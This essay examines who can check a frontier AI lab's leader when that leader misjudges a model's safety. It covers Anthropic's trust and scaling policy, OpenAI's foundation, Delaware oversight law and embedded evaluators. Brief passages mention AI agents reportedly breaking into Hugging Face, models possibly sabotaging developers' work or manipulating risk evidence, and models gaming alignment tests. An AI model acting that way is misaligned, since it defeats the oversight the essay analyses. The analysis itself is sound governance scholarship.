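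The trustees also have to find out that something is wrong. Before the listing, Anthropic had to notify them in advance of certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The writer loops thinks this notice was meant to let them act through their directors. But Anthropic might misjudge the safety of using a model itself, without any transfer, and a leader who believed the model was harmless would see little reason to tell the trustees.

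Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. One of the original five, Paul Christiano, was among the best-known researchers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He left in 2024 to work for the US government's AI Safety Institute. In October 2026, none of the four trustees was an AI safety researcher, and the fifth seat was empty. Turnover has also been quick. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, was joining as a trustee, but Lichtenberg's list of trustees in late October did not include him.

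The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote for one-year terms, which are renewable without limit. They must give the board's nominating committee advance notice, so Daniela Amodei hears about a candidate before the appointment. This gives the company a chance to object, though not a veto, and trustees who depend on Anthropic for most of what they know about it may take the objection seriously.

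### The charge that the trust is powerless

Outsiders had doubted the trust long before the listing. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracked how labs handled safety, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. Anthropic had not published the details, so nobody outside could tell whether the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked.

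AI Lab Watch later obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware. Anthropic had already acknowledged "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the charter revealed the voting thresholds and little else of importance. The project considered it mildly good news that the charter contained nothing worse, but it remained concerned. Anthropic had earlier said that the company and stockholders who had owned a large enough stake for long enough could go to court to enforce the trust agreement, but the public could not.

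Part of the criticism no longer holds. The trust has the right to elect four directors, the founders' share has no vote on those seats, and Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus after years of keeping it private. Trustees who can elect a majority of the board have real power, because that majority can dismiss the chief executive.

The power to override the trust is harder to dismiss. According to the June 2026 paper on OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures covered by Fortune, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the arrangement. In October, loops found that the charter itself gave other shareholders no way to overrule the trustees, because converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trustees' consent. Any power to dissolve the trust against their will therefore had to be in the trust agreement. Mowshowitz interprets the later prospectus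 as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The Class E stock is probably related, since it gives employees a vote on a few matters but no money.

If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has moved the power to override the trust from investors to insiders. This would protect the trust much better against the danger it was built for, because shareholders angry about a delayed model could not abolish it on their own. But that power would now belong to the chief executive's co-founders and staff, who are more likely than anyone else to share his view of a model. Employees might refuse to join in, which would be a real obstacle, but in OpenAI's 2023 crisis the staff overwhelmingly sided with the chief executive against the board.

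The trust can overrule Dario Amodei if its four directors are in place, hear about the problem, agree that he is wrong and act before the founders and staff unite against them. It would be a better check on a leader if changing the trust also required the consent of someone outside the company.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit has more power over its company's board than Anthropic's trust has. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The foundation kept about 26 percent of the shares and, more importantly, the right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Altman has no special share, so a majority of the company's board can dismiss him.

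Because OpenAI had begun as a charity, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the restructuring in court, but they negotiated conditions instead. Under OpenAI's agreement with California, the foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a model's risks and can halt its release, even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

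OpenAI's safety committee has a full veto over the release of a model, since Altman cannot override it alone. This veto is better suited to correcting a safety misjudgment than anything in Anthropic's share structure. Anthropic's trustees have to act by changing who sits on the board, whereas OpenAI's committee can stop one model and leave the chief executive in his job. Directors who think a leader they admire has made one mistake will find it much easier to stop a model than to dismiss him. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, but it is less clear that it could forbid further training or internal use.

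The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Much of his research is about adversarial examples, the altered inputs that Sutskever expected OpenAI to have dealt with by August 2017. In 2023 he and several colleagues showed how to automatically generate strings of text that made chatbots answer requests they had been trained to refuse. If a chief executive told this committee that a model could no longer be tricked, its chair would have years of experience disproving such claims. Kolter sits on the foundation's board, not the company's, but he may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.

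At the end of November 2025, a month after the restructuring, he was the only one of the foundation's eight directors who did not also sit on the company's board. The other seven included Altman. The foundation's power to remove the company's directors was therefore held mostly by those directors themselves. If the company's board accepted Altman's view that a model was safe and the foundation then reviewed the decision, seven of the eight reviewers would already have heard his case, and most of them would have agreed with it. Even if they were honest, they might find it hard to look at the evidence afresh.

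Delaware's attorney general tried to reduce the overlap by requiring that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, not serve on the company's board. These two can ask questions that the other directors have stopped asking, but they can't outvote the rest. One benefit of the overlap is that directors who attend the company's meetings know far more about the company than a separate body would. The arrangement probably helps the committee on balance, because one member has independent expertise and the others know the company's plans, though they also feel its commercial pressures.

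The agreement may not last in its present form. An expert quoted by Fortune said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it, should the structure make it hard to list the company's shares at a good price. "Sam Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants," he added. Altman would need the officials' consent, but Anthropic's founders and employees could make a comparable change without it if Mowshowitz has read the company's filing correctly.

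### The duty to monitor safety

Boards don't always use their power, and directors who trust a founder may prefer not to ask questions. Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI Group, limits how passive directors can be. Its courts rarely punish directors for an honest decision that turns out badly. But since the *Caremark* case of 1996, directors have had to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, and to pay attention to those reports.

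For two decades shareholders almost never won such cases. That began to change with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), in which a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker. Three people had died after listeria bacteria spread through the company's plants, and it had to recall all its products. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had heard almost nothing about them. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

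Blue Bell's directors answered that the company was subject to food safety regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. Delaware's Supreme Court found this inadequate. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream, so the directors had to make some effort of their own to monitor it. In general briefings, managers could leave out whatever they considered unimportant.

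Two years later Morgan Zurn, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX airliners had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Flight control software had repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and did not regularly discuss it. Employees' safety complaints had no set route to the directors. After the first crash, Dennis Muilenburg, who was both chief executive and chair, assured the board that the plane was safe. The board relied heavily on his assurances and did not investigate for itself.

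Zurn let the main claim against the directors proceed. She had to assume at that stage that the shareholders' allegations were true, and no trial followed, so the ruling did not establish what each director knew. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The company also agreed to recruit a director with experience in aviation safety, appoint an ombudsman for employees who raised safety concerns, and keep the chief executive and chair roles separate.

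Muilenburg may well have believed what he told the board, which makes Boeing's case more like an AI lab's problem than most corporate scandals. The remedy was to get information to the directors without going through him. For a lab whose only product is advanced AI, the safety of its models is surely as critical as food safety was to Blue Bell. Its board would be wise to have a safety committee, regular reports and a way for researchers to reach it. Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety committees. SSI has not announced one, but if it is a Delaware corporation, its directors owe the same duty of oversight, even if they trust Sutskever.

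The duty is easy to meet, though. Shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors made no real attempt to monitor the risk or knowingly ignored a warning. Directors who receive every report, ask sensible questions and then accept the founder's mistaken view have met the duty. A court would not decide whether 200 tests were enough. The claim also belongs to the company and its shareholders, so people harmed by a model would have to sue on other grounds.

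Delaware law helps directors who want to overrule the chief executive. In a public benefit corporation, a decision that balances profit against the public interest is lawful if the directors were informed, had no personal stake and reached a decision that a sensible person could agree with. Shareholders of a listed company can sue over that balance with as little as $2 million of stock between them, a tiny holding in a company the size of Anthropic. But they would struggle to win against a board that had read the test results and held back a model it thought dangerous, even if the delay cost billions and the chief executive turned out to be right about releasing it.

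## The case for an independent safety function inside the company

Supporters of an independent safety function accept that a board should be able to overrule the chief executive, but they doubt it will know when to. Directors meet a few times a year, while a lab may change its training methods or try out a new model in any week. Supporters therefore want the check to come from technical staff who see the work as it happens, are employed to assess risk, and don't depend on the leader for their jobs.

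Suppose a lab wants to know whether a model can break into a well-defended network, and the model succeeds on about one attempt in twenty. A single attempt will probably fail, but a tester who allows fifty has a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one success. A real attacker would try more than once. A researcher who runs such tests would immediately ask how many attempts the model had, while directors who read that it failed have no obvious reason to ask.

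That researcher also has to be willing to press the point. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman, despite being founders of OpenAI, kept quiet for a while about their concerns with Musk's plan for it because they feared losing their partners. A junior researcher whose manager wants to launch has more to lose than they did and is less likely to win the argument.

### Three lines of defense

Banks and insurers have long divided risk management into three lines of defense. The first line is the people who take the risks, such as traders and loan officers, and who remain responsible for them. The second line monitors those risks, sets limits and challenges the first line's estimates. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the first two are doing their jobs and reports to the board instead of to management.

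*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the model to AI companies. Researchers and product teams would form the first line, specialists in risk and compliance the second, and internal auditors the third. Jonas Schuett, who works at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organization, expected this arrangement to expose risks that nobody was covering, make existing safety practices work better, and help the board oversee management.

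In the network example, the first line runs the test with one attempt and reports a failure. The second line asks for fifty attempts and gets a different result. The third line, the auditor, notices that the lab has no rule about the number of attempts and tells the board that a year of reassuring scores may be wrong. The auditor can do this without suspecting anyone of lying, and nobody in the example has lied.

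The model also partly addresses Rickover's concern that when responsibility is shared, nobody is responsible. The three lines have different jobs, and the people who create a risk remain responsible for it, so a head of research can't excuse a bad release by saying the risk team didn't object.

Schuett made a longer case for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Internal auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett conceded that auditors would slow the company down, that senior managers could capture them, and that their value would depend on whether they could recognize a bad practice. The last problem looks hardest, because an auditor can confirm that a team ran every test it promised without being able to tell whether the tests were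 any good.

In *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (2015), Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto found that second-line staff at banks had often lacked both independence and expertise. An AI lab will find it hard to combine the two, because the people who best understand a new model are usually the ones who built it, and a risk team that has little contact with them will soon fall behind.

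### From test result to release decision

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules for judging whether a potentially dangerous model is safe enough. None of them closely follows the three lines model of risk management.

| Lab | Who assesses | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Technical teams | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board and its safety committee |
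| Anthropic | Internal experts, who draft a risk report | Other staff, and usually outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board |
| Google DeepMind | Technical teams, who write a safety case | — | A company council | Google's senior management |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two danger levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must have safeguards during development too. Below the Critical level, training can continue while the safeguards are unfinished.

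OpenAI's technical teams give their results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from several departments. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the panel can recommend release, ask for more testing or call for stronger protections. Altman or his delegate then accepts or rejects the advice. As chief executive, Altman also appoints the panel's members and chair.

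The panel sees far more of a model than any outside director. But its members owe their seats to the person they advise, and some presumably run teams with deadlines. They may be most useful when they put a disagreement on record. If they advise against a release and Altman goes ahead, the board's safety committee will know which question to reopen, and it can halt the release. But if they make the same mistake he does, the committee will have no disagreement to look into.

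At least some of the people reviewing such a disagreement could understand it. The foundation's board includes Kolter, and Stokel-Walker reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once served on Anthropic's trust, has been a member since September 2026.

Google DeepMind's rules are the vaguest about who decides. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the lab watches for "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The model can't go into general release until the "appropriate" governance body finds the argument adequate. The lab also extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses, which is a strength.

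An earlier version of the framework listed two Google DeepMind councils and a Google-wide trust and compliance council as examples of bodies that might review a lab's response to a dangerous capability. A reviewer elsewhere in Google does not need to please Kavukcuoglu, whereas few people inside a stand-alone lab are that independent of their chief executive. But Google also wants its models to launch, and the framework has no public rule for disagreements between a council and senior management.

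### Anthropic's risk reports

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July was still listed as current on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). Under the policy, internal experts assess the risks and draft a report. Other staff check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to do the same. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft and the criticism, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about any plans for development or release.

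They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the trust. This is a good rule because directors can read the staff's objections directly instead of relying on an executive's summary. The rule would be better still if directors received the objections before the decision.

Risk reports come out every three to six months rather than with each release. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Its Frontier Red Team also checks each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. Sharma notes that such assessments can lead the company to delay a model, restrict it or withhold it from general use.

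The deadline for publishing is looser for internal models. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Its staff review models sooner than that, since Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on review before internal deployment. But the board and the trust may learn the details of a decision only after employees have started using the model.

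The board and the trust have to approve a risk report in advance only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The marginal risk argument is that, although AI systems like Anthropic's are dangerous, this company's models add little to the danger its competitors would create anyway. A chief executive could easily use that argument to excuse almost anything, so it makes sense to require approval from the board and the trust.

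However, the rule does little to guard against misjudgments about safety. It applies when Anthropic has concluded that the industry is imposing a high level of risk. A leader who wrongly believes that a model is harmless doesn't need a marginal risk argument and can go ahead with the officer's agreement. The board's advance approval is therefore required only when the leader recognizes the danger. OpenAI's 2015 proposal for board consent had the same weakness.

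Anthropic could tie the board's approval to what a model can do, instead of to the argument for releasing it. Somebody would still have to judge the model's capabilities, and that is getting harder. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Board approval could work the same way, with a trigger low enough that the leader's opinion rarely decides whether approval is needed.

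### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The Responsible Scaling Officer is Anthropic's closest equivalent to a chief risk officer. The officer approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models, reviews major contracts, oversees the resources for carrying out the policy, and receives reports of violations. The officer also interprets the policy, which could include judging whether marginal risk has played a "major role" in a decision.

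Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held the post first. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the company's chief scientist, took over in October 2024. The current policy identifies the officer only as a designated member of staff. If Kaplan still holds the post, he both helps direct Anthropic's research and judges whether its results are safe, which puts him in both the first and second lines.

This arrangement has some merit. Kaplan understands the models as well as anyone, and a co-founder with a large fortune and a share in the founders' vote can risk annoying Dario Amodei. An ordinary employee might have more formal distance but far less standing. But "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", the 2020 paper that Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei wrote with others, showed that language models improve predictably with size. The three have worked on that idea for years, so Kaplan may share Amodei's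 deeper assumptions even if he is very good at catching Amodei's slips.

The policy has no rule about who appoints the officer, how long the officer serves or who can dismiss them, so those decisions presumably fall to the chief executive or the board. By contrast, guidelines that the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency adopted for large banks in 2014 gave the chief risk executive unrestricted access to the board. They also required the board or its risk committee to approve that executive's appointment, removal and pay.

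The policy also has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. Both are supposed to approve a risk report, and the officer's listed duties include approving relevant decisions, so presumably either can block a release. But if the chief executive can replace the officer, the chief executive can get around the officer's veto by doing so.

A deadlock might not reach the directors either. The two executives must notify the board and the trust after they approve a report, so the officer's refusal to approve one would not trigger a notice. The officer could call a director, and the trust receives regular briefings, but it would be safer for Anthropic to set a rule in advance that a disagreement stops the release and goes to the board within a few days.

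Sharma raises the same question about disagreements and proposes that companies record who overrides a pause, and why, before the release. Sharma would also have the finance chief calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before the company approves a launch. Both proposals would help an officer, who could otherwise face a leader with a detailed estimate of the lost revenue but only a vague account of the risk.

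Anthropic's reporting channel lets staff report suspected violations of the policy anonymously and choose among several recipients. If the report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. But a researcher who thinks the chief executive followed every step and still reached the wrong conclusion has no violation to report. That researcher's best option is the internal criticism of the risk report, which the board eventually sees.

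*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause is evidence that the company will give up revenue for safety when its chief executive favors doing so. The officer's veto would matter when Amodei wanted to release a model and the officer did not, so the pause doesn't test it.

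### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to the three lines than any of the labs' policies. The similarity may not be a coincidence, because Markus Anderljung, a GovAI researcher whom Schuett thanks in the 2022 paper, was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the Code's provisions on internal governance.

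Under the safety and security chapter, companies should assign four responsibilities for severe, large-scale risks. A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages them. Executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as the head of research, are responsible for managing those risks. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and must not also run research or product development. Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the arrangements are adequate.

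A company that makes these assignments, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have met the Code's requirement to divide responsibility clearly, though another arrangement might also meet it. The chapter also asks companies to give the people with these jobs enough money, staff, information and computing power, and to give risk assessors enough independence to be unbiased. It doesn't give the monitoring executive a veto over a release.

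If Kaplan is still both chief scientist and Responsible Scaling Officer, he could own the risks under this scheme but could not be the executive who monitors them. Anthropic may have given that job to someone else. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could help with monitoring, but the safe harbor calls for a named executive who stays out of research and product work, and it isn't clear that a panel of department heads meets that requirement.

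Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The EU's AI Act binds companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU whether or not they signed, and those that didn't must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

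OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes the company's safety practices under the Code and serves as the framework that California law requires. OpenAI published it in May 2026 and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The new document therefore explains the existing approach to regulators rather than replacing it.

SSI has released no model, so the Act probably doesn't reach it yet. Even if it did, SSI might benefit from the Code's lighter terms for small companies, which let them assign oversight to a single director. The EU defines small and medium-sized companies by their number of staff and either their revenue or their assets. A lab worth $32 billion could qualify if it had few employees, almost no sales and no disqualifying ties to its investors. SSI would still need an executive to monitor risk, and Levy would be the obvious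 choice.

### Box-ticking and safety as someone else's job

The main objection to a safety function is that it will produce paperwork instead of safety. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards reached roughly that conclusion about banks' "three lines of defence" after the financial crisis. In *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), it wrote that the system had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". Risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money, and in much of the system "processes were followed, but judgement was absent".

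Anthropic's first policy required a full round of safety tests every three months. The company later found that this schedule led teams to run tests frequently when they could have been improving them, and it extended the interval to six months.

In the policy's first year, one round of tests finished three days late, a delay that Anthropic says improved the results. Some tests that year didn't use basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the resulting risk was low. An inspector with a checklist would certainly catch the late tests but might miss the weak ones, which are far more likely to leave a dangerous ability undetected. The company now commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, which covers procedure but not whether its safety decisions were right.

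Anthropic responded partly by making its policy more flexible. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. The current version relies much more on written arguments about risk. Anthropic considers fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for future models and says it can't promise to meet alone the recommendations it makes for the whole industry.

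It is harder to write an argument without thinking than to fill in a checklist that way. But a written argument also gives more discretion to whoever judges it, and at Anthropic that is usually the chief executive and the officer. A crude rule can stop a leader who sincerely believes a model is safe, while a flexible rule may not unless someone independent judges the argument. It is probably best to keep a few fixed rules about who must approve a decision and let the people who understand the tests choose them.

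Anthropic also uses its AI model, Claude, as a critic, and the August risk report includes Claude's review of one of its risk assessments. Claude has no bonus to lose and can read everything, so it might spot a gap that a tired reviewer would miss. But Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems capable of doing much of the research behind a risk assessment might also be able to manipulate the evidence. Claude's review is a useful extra check, but it doesn't replace an independent human reviewer.

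The other common objection is that researchers will stop thinking about risk once it becomes another team's job. Someone choosing a training method makes dozens of small decisions that no risk team will see, and may take less care over them if they expect a later review to catch any problems. SSI's founders want to work on safety and capabilities together, which could avoid this. OpenAI gave a similar reason in May 2024 for breaking up the safety team that Sutskever and Leike had led, saying it would integrate the members' work across its research.

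The three lines model is meant to keep researchers responsible for the risks they create, and the EU Code also makes executives such as the head of research responsible for those risks. Whether researchers feel responsible depends on what happens to them when a reviewer finds a flaw. If promotions depend only on capability results, they will learn to treat the safety function as an obstacle. Spreading safety staff among the research teams may help those teams notice problems, but it also puts the staff under managers who answer for research targets, which may leave nobody free to object.

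Sharing the evidence widely is an easier way to keep researchers involved. Anthropic gives its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, enough to include many people outside the safety teams who could recognize a bad test. Until July 2026, it had promised them to all staff with regular clearance. The company narrowed the group because some of the information was highly sensitive and its workforce was growing. Most employees now receive a version with minimal redactions.

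## The case that internal checks need outside backing

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were among the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, and they left the board after he returned. Six months later, they argued in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (Toner and McCauley, 2024, *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*). Both had joined the board hoping that OpenAI's structure, with a nonprofit in charge of the business, could be a model for other companies. They thought that if any company could have governed itself safely, it was OpenAI, and that it had failed. They wanted governments to start building regulation at once.

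Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, rejected this account and said they found Altman open with them. Even if Toner and McCauley are right about what happened, one failure at one company can't show that every internal check will fail. Their case is stronger as an argument about what such checks depend on.

### How an honest leader weakens a check

Toner and McCauley blame profit for weakening internal checks, but a broader version of their argument applies even to a leader with no interest in money. Whoever appoints the reviewers, pays for the review and supplies the information can weaken the review, even unintentionally.

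An internal review can fail even when nobody breaks a rule or tells a lie. For example, a chief executive might sincerely believe that a model won't sabotage its developers' work. The chief executive picks reviewers who seem to have good judgment, and these tend to be researchers who have agreed with the chief executive before. The team that looks for sabotage gets little computing power, because there is probably nothing to find. It therefore runs fewer tests and finds less, which seems to prove the chief executive right. When one odd result does turn up, the chief executive leaves it out of the board's papers because it has an innocent explanation.

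Real labs have all of these weaknesses. Altman appoints OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, management controlled the computing budget of the safety team that Leike left, and Anthropic's trustees learn most of what they know about its models from Anthropic. The remedy is to give the check some power or protection that the leader can't take away, such as a right to publish or a legally protected job.

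Outside bodies also depend on others for money, staff and information. A regulator might rely on the lab for nearly everything it knows, and a charity might rely on donors who own shares in the lab. Moving a check outside the company helps only if the new arrangement makes the check less dependent on the leader.

### Evaluators who work inside the lab

A commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out in August that most of the people who could judge the safety of advanced models work for the companies that build them. It compared independent verification to a financial audit and suggested that verification would also let insurers cover the risks of advanced AI. Insurers currently have no outside assessment of catastrophic risk that they trust.

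Until recently, outside evaluators often received only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model can do harm inside the company long before customers get it. Much of the danger also depends on procedures that testing the model alone would miss, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use. Apollo cites the recent incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

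An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with staff-like access inside a lab. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Altman soon made a similar pledge. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had started to receive this access. The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

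Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in categories set in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the contents. However, Anthropic decides what falls within each category, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

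These terms are much better than METR's earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto their review or cut any part of it, and they saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic cut nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but evaluators with a contract like that can't promise in advance that readers will hear bad news.

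In METR's first large assessment after the announcement, Anthropic had a broader right to redact than it had described. The assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looks at how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

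That allowed for a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that Anthropic's July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A director who reads that can ask Amodei a specific question, even without the missing evidence.

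### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's agreements give outsiders less access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyzes what happens inside them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

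| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | About the same as the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports | One report, covering released models only |
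| Redaction | Categories set in advance, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

METR's work at OpenAI may be the most valuable of the four. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. This access lets it examine how a model came to behave as it does, which a tester with only the finished model has to guess.

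Goodfire is less of a check because it mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

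Under Apollo's agreement, its staff can talk to OpenAI's researchers, but they can't publish what they hear unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Suppose a researcher tells Apollo that a safety test is too easy, and OpenAI's managers sincerely disagree. The managers would have no reason to confirm the researcher's view. Apollo could then say publicly that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, but readers might never learn what was wrong with the test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) correctly calls the right to explain such limits essential.

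Transluce has the most useful term in any of these agreements. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its complete, unredacted findings will go to the OpenAI foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. It can't publish results about internal-only models, but the committee will presumably see them. An outsider who finds a mistake can therefore report it to directors with the power to act. Anthropic should likewise ensure that METR's unredacted findings reach the directors elected by Anthropic's trust.

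Nothing public suggests that either company has given up the right to end an arrangement early. OpenAI's short terms add to the problem. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while negotiating for the access it needs for a second.

### What the evaluators still depend on

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answered its own question with a flat no, a month before Anthropic announced its terms. METR can stay at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't make them leave. METR also has only about 35 employees, far too few to follow everything a company with thousands of staff does.

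Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR refuses cash from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models, which would be expensive to buy. By its own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a shared research center that hosts some of them. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Such a rule can limit financial ties more easily than friendships. When a leader is honestly mistaken, the greater danger is that METR's staff would share their friends' assumptions, rather than that they would cover for them.

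The October terms partly address this objection. If METR can publish a critical report without permission, Anthropic can't suppress it, and expelling METR afterward would badly hurt Anthropic's reputation. That gives METR some influence, but it can't delay a model, and its influence depends on how much Anthropic cares about its reputation at the time. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and access. If a law guaranteed that access, METR's position would be much closer to a bank examiner's.

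Another common objection is that outsiders lack the context to understand what they see. The agreements do much better on this point, because METR can now read internal material and question the people who produced it. Apollo and Transluce have similar but more limited access. Transluce can ask for more access and will tell readers which requests OpenAI refused.

More context won't always settle the question, though. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a reason to expect such uncertainty. A financial auditor checks a company's books against accounting standards, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment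 tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra doesn't want the public to rely on an evaluator's private judgment, because researchers can't develop better standards from evidence they never see. Redacting the evidence and publishing only the conclusion therefore creates a serious problem, and it leaves readers to choose between the leader's opinion and METR's.

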